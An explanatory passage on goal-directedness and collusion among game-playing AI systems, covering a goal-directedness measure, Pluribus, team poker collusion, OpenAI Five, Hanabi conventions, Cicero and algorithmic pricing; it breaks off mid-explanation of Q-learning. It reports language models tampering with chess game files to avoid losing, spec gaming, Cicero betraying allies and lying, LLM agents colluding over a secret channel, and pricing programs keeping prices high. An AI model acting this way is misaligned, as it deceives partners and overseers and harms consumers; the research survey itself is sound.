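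### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max over π′ in Π(U) of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa(D)) − log(1/n(D)) ) ]

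U is a utility function, which scores each outcome the system might be pursuing. The sum runs over the system's decisions, D. Pa(D) is the information a decision depends on, and n(D) is the number of options. Π(U) is a set of model players. For each achievable average score, the set contains the player that achieves that score while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible, so it includes bad players as well as good ones. E is the average over what the real system does, and "max" selects the model player that best predicts the system's behavior.

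The standard example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Guessing at random gives each direction a probability of one half, and the natural logarithm of one half is −0.69. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model player does too, and its average log probability is −0.50. The mouse's MEG is the difference between these two numbers, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

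Decisions with more options allow higher scores. White has 20 possible first moves in chess, so the first move could contribute up to log 20, or about 3.0, and the contributions add up over a game. A strong program should therefore score very highly for winning. A program equally good at losing on purpose would also score very highly, because the measure depends only on how well the goal of winning predicts the program's choices, whether it pursues that goal or avoids it.

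MacDermott and colleagues proved two results about their measure of goal-directedness that bear on chess. First, a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, so Stockfish has no goal-directedness toward tomorrow's weather, however strong it becomes. Second, if a program's moves can affect who gets the trophy only through the result of the game, the program must score at least as highly for the result as for the trophy. This fits the view that any goal a chess program has concerns the game itself.

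However, the formula does not settle the LessWrong dispute, because it measures behaviour only in the situations a system encounters. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it may not distinguish a true goal from one that only fits those situations, and the four objectives in the table above differ in this way. They tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares and warn that it may be impractical for much larger problems.

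Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask how one could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. Similarly, winning at chess and winning before move 80 would usually call for the same moves. Whoever sets up the calculation has to choose which goals to compare. They also point out that the method assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not respond to it. When two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This limits the method's use for studying systems that act together.

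*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system that fails may lack the goal or only the ability, and proposes studying behaviour and internal representations together. Stockfish's code removes much of this ambiguity. When somebody closes the program and it does nothing, it has no plan to stay open that it failed to carry out.

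### Whether more computing power would change anything

A LessWrong poster suspected that Yudkowsky and many others believe even a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. A MIRI employee had never heard anyone say this, and guessed that anyone who believed it would be using "chess bot" broadly enough to include systems like ChatGPT, which can also play chess.

Chess is finite if the rules force a draw after enough moves without progress. Given unlimited time and memory, Stockfish could then search every line to its end, establish whether each position is won, drawn or lost, and output a perfect move. The search could not discover anything else, because its tree contains only chess positions.

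The answer could be different for a program whose search also affects the computer it runs on. Such a program might learn through self-play and have a network that controls how widely its search spreads. A wider search uses more memory, and when a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may shut down another program to free some. The chess program could then search further and play better for the rest of the game. Over many games, training might reinforce the habit of searching very widely at the start. The chess program would then be shutting down other programs and taking their memory, roughly as Omohundro predicted, without representing either the programs or the memory.

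This would happen only if the programmers carelessly set no effective limit on memory and the benefit were large enough to influence training. In ordinary AlphaZero it might never be large enough, because the network guides the search less directly. The idea is not absurd, though, since a tic-tac-toe program produced by simulated evolution learned to make the board so large that its opponents crashed.

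In such cases a program affects things outside the game through a side effect that its designers did not think of as an output, and training rewards it for using that side effect.

### Language models at the same board

A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *Can you offer more explanation for*, said that Stockfish cannot edit the file that records the position, but a much more general system told to win might cheat. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested something close to this in 2025. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues had language models play losing games against Stockfish with access to the game's files.

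Some of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They included o1-preview and o3 from OpenAI and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a substantial fraction of trials, reasoning models interfered with the game's software instead of playing on and losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar things only after the researchers hinted that normal play would not work.

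Stockfish was by far the best chess player involved, so skill at chess can't explain the contrast between it and the language models. Some of the language models, facing a stronger opponent, found a way around it outside the game. By Soares's test, this is better evidence of wanting to win than anything Stockfish does, even though the models had that aim only because somebody had given it to them.

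Access to the files was necessary but not enough, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left them alone until they got a hint. This somewhat supports the poster's view that training matters as well as the range of outputs. The result does not test the poster's prediction about a language model trained to excel at chess, because these models were following an instruction to win.

More recent models still behave this way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies for specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task in a way its designers did not intend. Training models to reason through reinforcement learning made it substantially more common, and so did letting them reason for longer. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from tricks rewarded during training and how much from the general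 style of reasoning that such training produces. In most of their tests, at least one model rarely gamed the specification.

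## Five copies of a poker program against one human

Two chess programs have nothing to gain by cooperating, so it is no surprise that they never do. Six-player poker is a better test because two players can profit together at the expense of the other four, even though all six players' results still add up to zero. Human cheats do this by, for example, secretly telling each other their cards or raising each other's bets until a player caught between them folds a good hand.

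In 2019 Brown and Sandholm published Pluribus, the first program to beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In this form of poker, each player holds two private cards and bets over four rounds as shared cards appear on the table. In one of their experiments, five copies of Pluribus played against one human.

### How Pluribus learned

Pluribus learned by self-play, starting from random bets and using no human games. Its training method was counterfactual regret minimisation. After each practice hand, the program reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much money that player would have made with every other option at each decision. It could do this because it had the strategies of all six players. An option's regret is the amount it would have earned minus the amount the player's current strategy earned on average.

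Suppose that a seat chooses at random between three options with these average results.

| Option | Average result | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fold (give up the hand) | −$100 | −$90 |
| Call (match the last bet) | +$20 | +$30 |
| Raise | +$50 | +$60 |

Choosing at random loses $10 on average, so the regret for raising is $50 − (−$10), or $60. A common version of the method then plays each option with positive regret in proportion to that regret, so next time the seat would call a third of the time and raise two-thirds of the time. Regrets add up from hand to hand, so the strategy stabilizes as training goes on.

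This calculation counts only the seat's own money. Suppose two copies had developed a habit of going easy on each other. Whenever one passed up a profitable bet against the other, its regret for not betting would grow, and the habit would fade. This would happen even if the habit earned the two seats more in total, because the training never adds their winnings together.

Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144 to rent. It produced a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round, then usually searches for a better strategy for its current situation.

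The search looks only a limited distance ahead. Beyond that point, it assumes each player can finish the hand in one of four ways: by following the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that favor folding, calling or raising. This steers Pluribus away from plans that an opponent could easily counter. Before acting, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets reveal as little as possible about its cards. A colluding player would benefit if some of its bets told its partner about its cards.

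### Two matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm measured results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player has to make at the start of each hand. If it is $100, a result of 48 means $4.80 a hand.

| | One copy, five professionals | Five copies, one professional |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Professionals | 13, playing five at a time | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, 5,000 hands each |
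| Average result per hand | Pluribus won 48 | The professional lost 32 |
| Standard error | 25 | 15 |

The standard error measures how far luck is likely to have moved the average. Both results were statistically significant by Brown and Sandholm's test, so Pluribus was probably the stronger player in both matches.

Neither figure measures collusion. One program won the first amount from five people, and one person lost the second to five programs, or about 6 per copy. Luck could also easily produce the 16-point gap between them. More importantly, a professional playing against five better players will lose whether or not they work together. Measuring collusion would require comparing the same person's losses against five copies that each play for themselves with their losses against five copies that play for their combined winnings. Brown and Sandholm were testing skill and did not make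 this comparison.

"Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker" explains that the copies "could not intentionally collude" because Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents or know who they are. A copy could not tell which seat held the human, so it was as ready to take money from the other copies as from Elias. It also could not start to favour a player who had favoured it. In the match between one copy and human professionals, by contrast, every player kept the same alias throughout so that the others could learn his habits.

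This leaves open whether the copies ganged up by accident. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a simple game in which this can happen. Two players are attacking each other, so a third leaves himself undefended. If both then turn on him, he loses twice, although they made no agreement. A strategy that did well in self-play can fail this way when the other players change theirs.

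MacQueen and Wright suspect that good players of Texas hold'em avoid most of this danger because their games are close to a set of separate two-player contests. In a game made up only of such contests, opponents can hurt a player no more by acting together than by acting separately. Hold'em is too large to check directly, so MacQueen and Wright trained strategies for three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. When these strategies played each other, a set of separate two-player contests matched their payoffs to within about 0.009 units. By MacQueen and Wright's formula, a strategy would lose at most about 0.026 units a hand from playing against strategies trained in other runs.

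*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on the bluffing game Liar's Poker, points out that most hold'em players fold in the first betting round, which leaves only two players in a large share of hands, so it is unclear how well a program like Pluribus would do if everyone stayed in. Early folding also means that the five copies had fewer chances to gang up, even by accident, than the number of seats suggests.

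### What a shared coin is worth

A much simpler game shows what deliberate collusion would require. Two partners and an adversary each choose heads or tails at the same time. The partners win if they match each other and differ from the adversary.

Suppose first that the partners choose independently, one playing heads with probability p and the other with probability q. If the adversary plays tails, they win when both choose heads, which has probability pq. If the adversary plays heads, they win with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). They can guarantee only the smaller of these two numbers. Multiplied together, the numbers give

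p(1 − p) × q(1 − q).

Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can be more than 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller number is at most 1/4. The partners reach 1/4 if each tosses their own fair coin.

Now suppose the partners toss one coin together before the game, out of the adversary's sight, and both play whatever it shows. They always match, and the adversary guesses the coin correctly half the time, so the partners win with probability 1/2. If the adversary sees the coin, the partners never win. The partners need a shared secret and a reason to act on it, but they don't need to talk during the game or play more skilfully.

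Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) analysed an equivalent game in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* and calculated how much a shared coin can help the team. With n players in total, all but one on the team, and m options each, it can multiply the team's guaranteed payoff by as much as m to the power n − 2. For three partners with ten options each, that is a factor of 100. The gain is usually much smaller, and was only about 15 per cent in large three-player games with random payoffs.

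Partners can also get stuck. Suppose all three players have settled on heads. The partners win nothing, but neither can do better by switching alone, because they would no longer match. This is a Nash equilibrium, and Basilico and colleagues use a similar case to show that partners who act separately can do far worse than partners who plan together. Training that adjusts one player at a time does not reveal that switching to tails together would help.

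### Poker programs that do collude

According to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), the study of such teams goes back to a 1997 paper by Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller. They introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, in which partners with the same payoff choose the strategies that guarantee them the most against an adversary:

guaranteed payoff = max over the partners' strategies of min over the adversary's strategies of E[partners' combined winnings]

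E is the average over the cards and any random choices. In the original version, the partners agree on their strategies but randomize separately, like the partners with two coins. A later version adds a coordination device, which acts as the shared coin by secretly picking a joint plan before each game.

A joint plan can also turn public moves into private messages. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one partner learns a secret bit and then announces a bit that everyone can hear. The partners win if the second partner guesses the secret and the adversary does not. If they have privately tossed a coin beforehand, they can agree that the announcement is true on heads and false on tails. The second partner then always knows the secret, while the adversary learns nothing, so the team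 wins half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Poker partners could use their bets in the same way.

In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (2021), Farina, Celli and colleagues, including Sandholm, the co-author of Pluribus, studied how two poker players should play when colluding against a third. Their method begins with self-play by regret minimisation, much like Pluribus's training, but credits each partner with the sum of both partners' winnings. It then finds the best probabilities for choosing among the joint plans that self-play produced.

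In a version of Leduc poker with two card ranks, one round of this self-play gave the partners a plan that could lose 3.33 units a hand. After 1,000 rounds, the best mixture of plans guaranteed them a gain of 0.65. The full method then added better plans until it reached the highest possible guarantee, 0.84. A separate calculation limited the number of joint plans the partners could choose from.

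| Joint plans available | Guaranteed winnings per hand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.84 |

A shared coin makes no difference when the partners have only one plan. Adding a second plan nearly triples their winnings, and a third brings them close to the maximum. MacQueen and Wright found that ordinary self-play in a similar game produces play close to separate two-player contests, so these partners have probably found a way of playing that ordinary self-play doesn't find.

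Collusion isn't always profitable. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*, studied three-player Kuhn poker, an even simpler game in which each player gets one card. With a 12-card deck, partners who randomised separately lost 0.055 units a hand to the adversary, while partners with a shared plan lost 0.014. In decks of 8 to 12 cards, sharing a plan cut the loss by 59 to 77 per cent. The adversary had the advantage of acting last. When Farina and colleagues made the adversary act first or second in the 12-card game, the partners made a profit.

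Designing the team is easier if the partners can secretly show each other their cards during play. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) explains that the team then amounts to a single player, so the usual methods for two-player games apply. If the partners can't share their cards, each knows things the others don't, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the amount of private information. Carminati and colleagues' method is among the fastest available, but it works best when the partners have little private information. Farina's and Zhang's groups used small decks in their poker experiments, and none of the games came near the size of six-player hold'em.

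Most of this research also assumes that the partners care only about their combined winnings. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) considers partners who cooperate but each have their own payoff, as human cheats often do. It proves that finding the best arrangement for the team is NP-hard even with three players, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

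### Alliances that nobody designs in

In these poker studies, the researchers decided who was on the team. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs that each play for themselves would learn to form teams. It used a game called Gifting, in which three players start with five chips each. On every turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins one point, and players who tie for first share it.

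If all three players throw their chips away, they tie and get a third of a point each. If two of them give their chips to each other instead, those two get half a point each and the third gets nothing. Three programs trained by reinforcement learning did not discover this exchange and soon learned to throw everything away. A gift that isn't returned helps only the rival, and early in training none of the programs reliably returned gifts.

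Hughes and colleagues then made three changes, each in a separate experiment:

- They replaced one program with a simple bot that copied whatever the first program did. The first program learned to give it chips, and the two tied for first place.
- They let programs offer each other contracts, which the game enforced when two offers matched. Two programs with this ability consistently shut out a third that lacked it.
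- They replaced enforcement with a penalty for breaking a contract. Alliances still formed, but only because the researchers forced the programs to sign some contracts during training. Otherwise the programs would have broken so many at first that they would have learned never to sign.

The programs that signed contracts had the same neural network as the ones that failed, apart from an extra part for making offers, so greater intelligence doesn't explain their success. Contracts gave them a way to rely on a partner. The problem is also common. In 54 per cent of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, one player who stuck to a fixed strategy could leave the other two in a similar position, where they would do better by cooperating but each had a reason not to.

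Language models find allies more easily. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered a secret channel to language-model agents competing in a game. Agents that accepted it used it against the other players. In one exchange, an agent called Mike greeted another called Luke as an "unbreakable ally" and proposed that they eliminate a third player. The copies of Pluribus had no names for one another and no channel for making such an offer.

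## Programs trained to play with partners

Pluribus's training rewarded each copy only for its own winnings, so the copies never learned to help one another. In April 2019, a few months before Pluribus appeared, five copies of a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game. Their training did reward them for one another's success.

### How OpenAI Five shared its rewards

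In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, or hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a system in which five copies of one neural network controlled a team. Each copy received about 16,000 values describing what its team could see, and chose an action roughly seven times a second. All five received nearly the same input, including part of one another's processed input, plus a label identifying their own hero. OpenAI Five beat the champion team, OG, in two straight games, then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

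Winning or losing comes too late in a game to teach a beginner much, so OpenAI added smaller rewards along the way. A hero gained a little for each unit of gold it collected, for instance, and lost 1 point for dying. About half of these rewards went to one hero alone, which could set teammates against each other, like footballers whose club pays them by the goal. OpenAI dealt with this through a setting called team spirit, written τ:

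credited reward = (1 − τ) × the player's own reward + τ × the team's average reward

Suppose one player earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the team's average is 2.

| Team spirit | Credit to the player who earned 10 | Credit to each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 |

The credits add up to 10 in every row, so team spirit changes only each player's share of the reward. When team spirit is 1.0, all five copies have the same objective, so the team has a shared aim.

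Full sharing works poorly early in training, however. A hero that wanders aimlessly is rewarded whenever a teammate does something good, which makes it hard to identify the actions that helped. In a small-scale test, the programs improved fastest at the beginning with team spirit at 0, but settings of 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. OpenAI therefore raised the setting from 0.3 to 1.0 during the original ten-month training run. In a later two-month rerun, OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 0.8, and the resulting program won over 98 per cent of its games against the original. The rerun also used OpenAI's final design from the first day, so the result doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0.

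The copies learned to fight in large groups and to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. This means weaker heroes go without gold to help the team.

In 80 per cent of training games, the current network also controlled the opposing team. Each game then had ten copies of the same network, and each copy helped four of the others and fought the remaining five. OpenAI made the contest zero-sum by subtracting the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. Because the copies had the same weights and were equally intelligent, only the way OpenAI divided the rewards could explain which of them cooperated.

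DeepMind also trained programs to play Capture the Flag in teams in a three-dimensional video game. It trained a population of them and kept changing the teams, so each program had to learn to work with different teammates.

### Larger networks in two games

OpenAI decided how much of the reward its players would share. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) instead gave each program only its own reward and watched whether cooperation would develop. They used two two-player games, including the apple game that Fortune reported on.

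In the apple game, Gathering, a player gets 1 point for each apple. Hitting the other player twice with the laser removes that player from the game for a while. The hits earn no points, but they leave the shooter with all the apples. In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase an animal. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

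The programs learned by trial and error, and their training treated the other player as part of the environment. In the game Wolfpack, they hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was large. Some wolves met first and then went hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues then sorted the trained programs into cooperative and uncooperative ones, paired them in every combination and recorded their scores. Under many settings, both games were prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by being uncooperative whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Based on the payoffs alone, one would therefore expect programs to behave much the same way in both games.

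They did not when Leibo and colleagues changed the size of the neural networks.

| Change to the programs | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More firing | More hunting together |
| More weight on future rewards | More firing | More hunting alone |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less firing | More hunting together |

Leibo and colleagues explain the first row by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Picking apples is easy and hardly depends on the other player, while hitting a moving rival with a laser is difficult. In Wolfpack, a wolf can learn to hunt alone, but a joint hunt requires both wolves to adjust to each other. The larger network was better at learning the harder behaviour, which was hostile in the apple game and cooperative in Wolfpack.

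The experiment compared only two sizes of network, both tiny by modern standards, and Leibo and colleagues did not test their explanation separately. But with Wolfpack included, the results count equally against the expectation that more capable programs will become hostile and the expectation that they will cooperate.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Even programs with identical objectives can fail to cooperate if they did not train together. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one in each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can give a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. The game ends if they play three wrong cards.

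Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Two copies of a program that train together can settle on any code. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that hinted at one particular colour to mean "discard your first card". A program from a different run of the same training method took this hint to mean "play your second card".

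To measure the damage, Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs with each of several methods. They compared each program's score in self-play with its score in cross-play, where its partner came from a separate training run.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task, judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
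| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Each program in the first row plays almost perfectly with copies of itself but disastrously with the other programs. The programs have the same objective, the same rules and about the same skill, and lack only a shared code for communicating.

A simpler game illustrates other-play, the method Hu and colleagues invented. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both pick at random from the nine better levers, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points, whereas if both pick the tenth, they always earn 0.9. The tenth lever is the only one that two strangers can single out, because nothing distinguishes the other nine. A program trained by ordinary self-play never chooses it, because the program practises with its own copy and the two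 can settle on one of the levers worth 1 point.

Other-play prevents this by relabelling the game differently for each partner during training. It looks for the strategy π that maximises

average over relabellings φ of score(π, φ(π)),

where φ(π) is the same strategy playing under the new labels. In Hanabi, a card that one copy sees as blue may look red to the other. A code in which "blue" means "discard" then fails during training, so the programs don't adopt it. The method does not eliminate private codes altogether. One program learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

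Other-play also helped with human partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. The humans averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the first and 85 per cent with the second.

### Learning to play with strangers

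Programs can avoid misunderstandings by doing without conventions, as in the simplest version of the method in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). In three-player Hanabi, programs trained this way scored 20.52 with their own copies (self-play) and 20.41 with independently trained partners (cross-play). Other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36 in the same test. Giving up conventions made the programs compatible with unfamiliar partners but lowered their self-play score by over three points.

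Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a simpler method that almost closes the gap in Hanabi. During training, they gave the programs a much larger bonus than usual for keeping their choices random, which discourages them from settling early on an arbitrary code. After training, each program stops choosing at random and plays the action to which it has given the highest probability. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy. But that strategy can be bad, and in Yokai, another cooperative card game, it was extremely poor.

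Programs trained the same way may coordinate with each other but not with other partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested Hanabi programs with two other kinds of partner. The first were bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) that had learned to imitate human players from game records. The second was a bot that follows a set of conventions published by human players. The table gives the average scores.

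| Program | Self-play | Cross-play | Bots imitating humans | Bot following published conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

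The programs in the second row have learned to work together almost perfectly, but they have become no easier for outsiders to play with and are nearly useless with the bot that follows human conventions.

Language models wrote the programs in the third and fourth rows. Chirra and colleagues gave each model the rules of the game and up to two hours to write and test a program that would work well with unknown partners. The model could test the program only by having it play with copies of itself. The finished program then played without the language model's help, so it was a narrow system written by a general-purpose one. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play and also rewarded it for choosing the same moves as such a program. The network kept most of the skill that self-play produces and learned conventions that others could follow.

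Language models learn from much of the same human writing, which may be why programs they write separately work well together. Chirra and colleagues point out that human strangers also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. The researchers doubt that the models had simply memorised good solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, yet its programs beat every earlier method there in cross-play.

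Chirra and colleagues used the same cooking game to test whether more capable models write more cooperative programs. They asked each model to write programs that would score as highly as possible with their own copies and, as a separate task, programs that would do well with strangers. More capable models did better at both tasks. But when the task was to do well with copies, their programs also had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they relied more on private conventions. As in Gathering and Wolfpack, greater ability made the programs better at whatever earned the reward, which sometimes made them worse partners for others.

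### Facebook's bargaining programs

In 2017 many newspapers reported that two Facebook programs had invented a secret language and that the company had shut them down in alarm. The programs came from an experiment on bargaining in English over books, hats and balls, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Each program had its own point values for the objects, which added up to 10, and could not see the other's.

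Suppose two programs must divide one book, two hats and three balls. Program A values the book at 4 points and each hat at 3, while program B values the book at 1 and each ball at 3. If A takes the book and hats and B takes the balls, A gets 10 points and B gets 9. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, so each has a reason to make a deal as well as to push for a better one.

The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. Lewis and colleagues then trained them to get more points, and had them simulate how a conversation might continue before choosing what to say. Some learned to show interest in an object worthless to them so that they could later concede it.

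| Program's dialogues with humans | Dialogues ending in a deal | Program's points per deal | Program's points overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Trained for points, with simulation | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

The second program drove a harder bargain but reached fewer deals, so it earned no more overall than the first.

The supposed secret language appeared when two programs trained together. Their rewards depended only on the deal, so each program's messages could drift from English as long as the other responded usefully. Despite its alarming headline, the Express Tribune's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they started 'chatting' in their own language* quoted an ordinary explanation from Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, who suggested that repeating "the" five times might be a request for five copies of an object.

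The Independent reported that the researchers had not panicked and that, according to Lewis, they wanted programs that could talk to people. The researchers kept one program fixed during training, so the other had to keep using language that an imitator of humans could follow. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) described the affair as a pair of "dumb bots" exchanging bits of information. This slightly understates the programs' ability, since they could bargain quite well, but it is more accurate than the headlines. Like the Hanabi codes, their private code developed because no outsider had to understand it. The programs got no reward for hiding anything.

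### Cicero's alliances

Diplomacy is a harder test of negotiation because its players can break their promises. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for territory. They talk privately before each turn and then submit their moves. The powers start fairly evenly matched, so players need allies to get ahead, but each aims to win alone.

In 2022, Meta built Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) explains that it combined a language model with a planning system. Cicero first worked out a set of moves, and the language model then wrote messages to suit them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

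Cicero could therefore propose an alliance to a human player and coordinate attacks with that player while playing only for its own victory. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, argues that Cicero systematically betrayed its allies once they no longer helped it win, and describes a promise that Cicero never planned to keep. After a technical failure stopped it from playing for ten minutes, Cicero explained its absence with a made-up story about a girlfriend.

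Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure how often this happened. They ran 24 games that mixed humans with copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20 of them. Before each round of talks, they recorded what every player planned to do, to compare plans, promises and final moves.

| Measure | Cicero dealing with humans | Humans dealing with humans |
|---|---|---|
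| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero broke its word about half as often as the humans did, although they suspected it of lying twice as often. These figures don't refute *AI Deception*. Only about half of the broken commitments that the automatic detector flagged were real, and the detector could miss the betrayal of a loosely worded alliance. The rate is also calculated per message, regardless of timing, so a player who keeps a hundred small promises and breaks one at the decisive moment will look honest.

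Copies of Cicero did not particularly favour one another. They adopted 7.0 per cent of the moves another copy suggested, compared with 8.6 per cent of those a human suggested. However, they broke commitments to other copies in 0.57 per cent of messages, slightly less often than they broke commitments to humans.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with seven copies of Cicero and no humans. In each game, only three of the copies could exchange messages. Some of these trios sent messages about moves, while others received random messages from old games as a comparison. Real messages about moves added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. If copies of a program naturally joined forces whenever they could talk, the trios should have had a large advantage.

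## Pricing programs that keep prices high

Programs much simpler than Cicero have learned to coordinate without any way to send messages, whereas copies of Cicero gained almost nothing from being able to write to one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market and rewarded each only for its own profit. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price and to answer a price cut with a short price war.

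### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose two sellers both charge a high price and each earn 10 a week. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 15 that week. Two sellers who expected to compete for only one week would both cut their prices.

Sellers who meet every week have more to consider, because the rival can respond. Suppose it charges a low price from the next week on, which leaves both of them with 6 a week. Whether undercutting still pays depends on how much a seller cares about later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of earning 1 next week. The two plans are then worth

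keep the price high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

undercut now: 15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the price high is at least as good when 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, or δ ≥ 5/9. A seller that values next week's profit at 56 per cent or more of this week's should keep its price high.

The low prices don't have to last forever to make undercutting a mistake. Undercutting gains 5 at once, and each later week of low prices costs 4 before discounting. At a weekly discount factor of 0.95, two such weeks cost 3.8 + 3.6, or 7.4, which is more than the gain.

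This reasoning applies only to a seller that can react to its rival's earlier prices and gives weight to later profits. AlphaZero could not keep a bargain to trade wins because its input leaves out earlier games. Calvano and colleagues' programs also receive very little information, but it includes both sellers' prices from the previous period.

### How a Q-learning program sets a price

The programs use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that dates from 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action it can take. The entry Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total discounted profit from taking action a in situation s and then taking the highest-rated action in each later situation.

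In the main experiment, each seller could choose from 15 prices. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the one entry it had just used:

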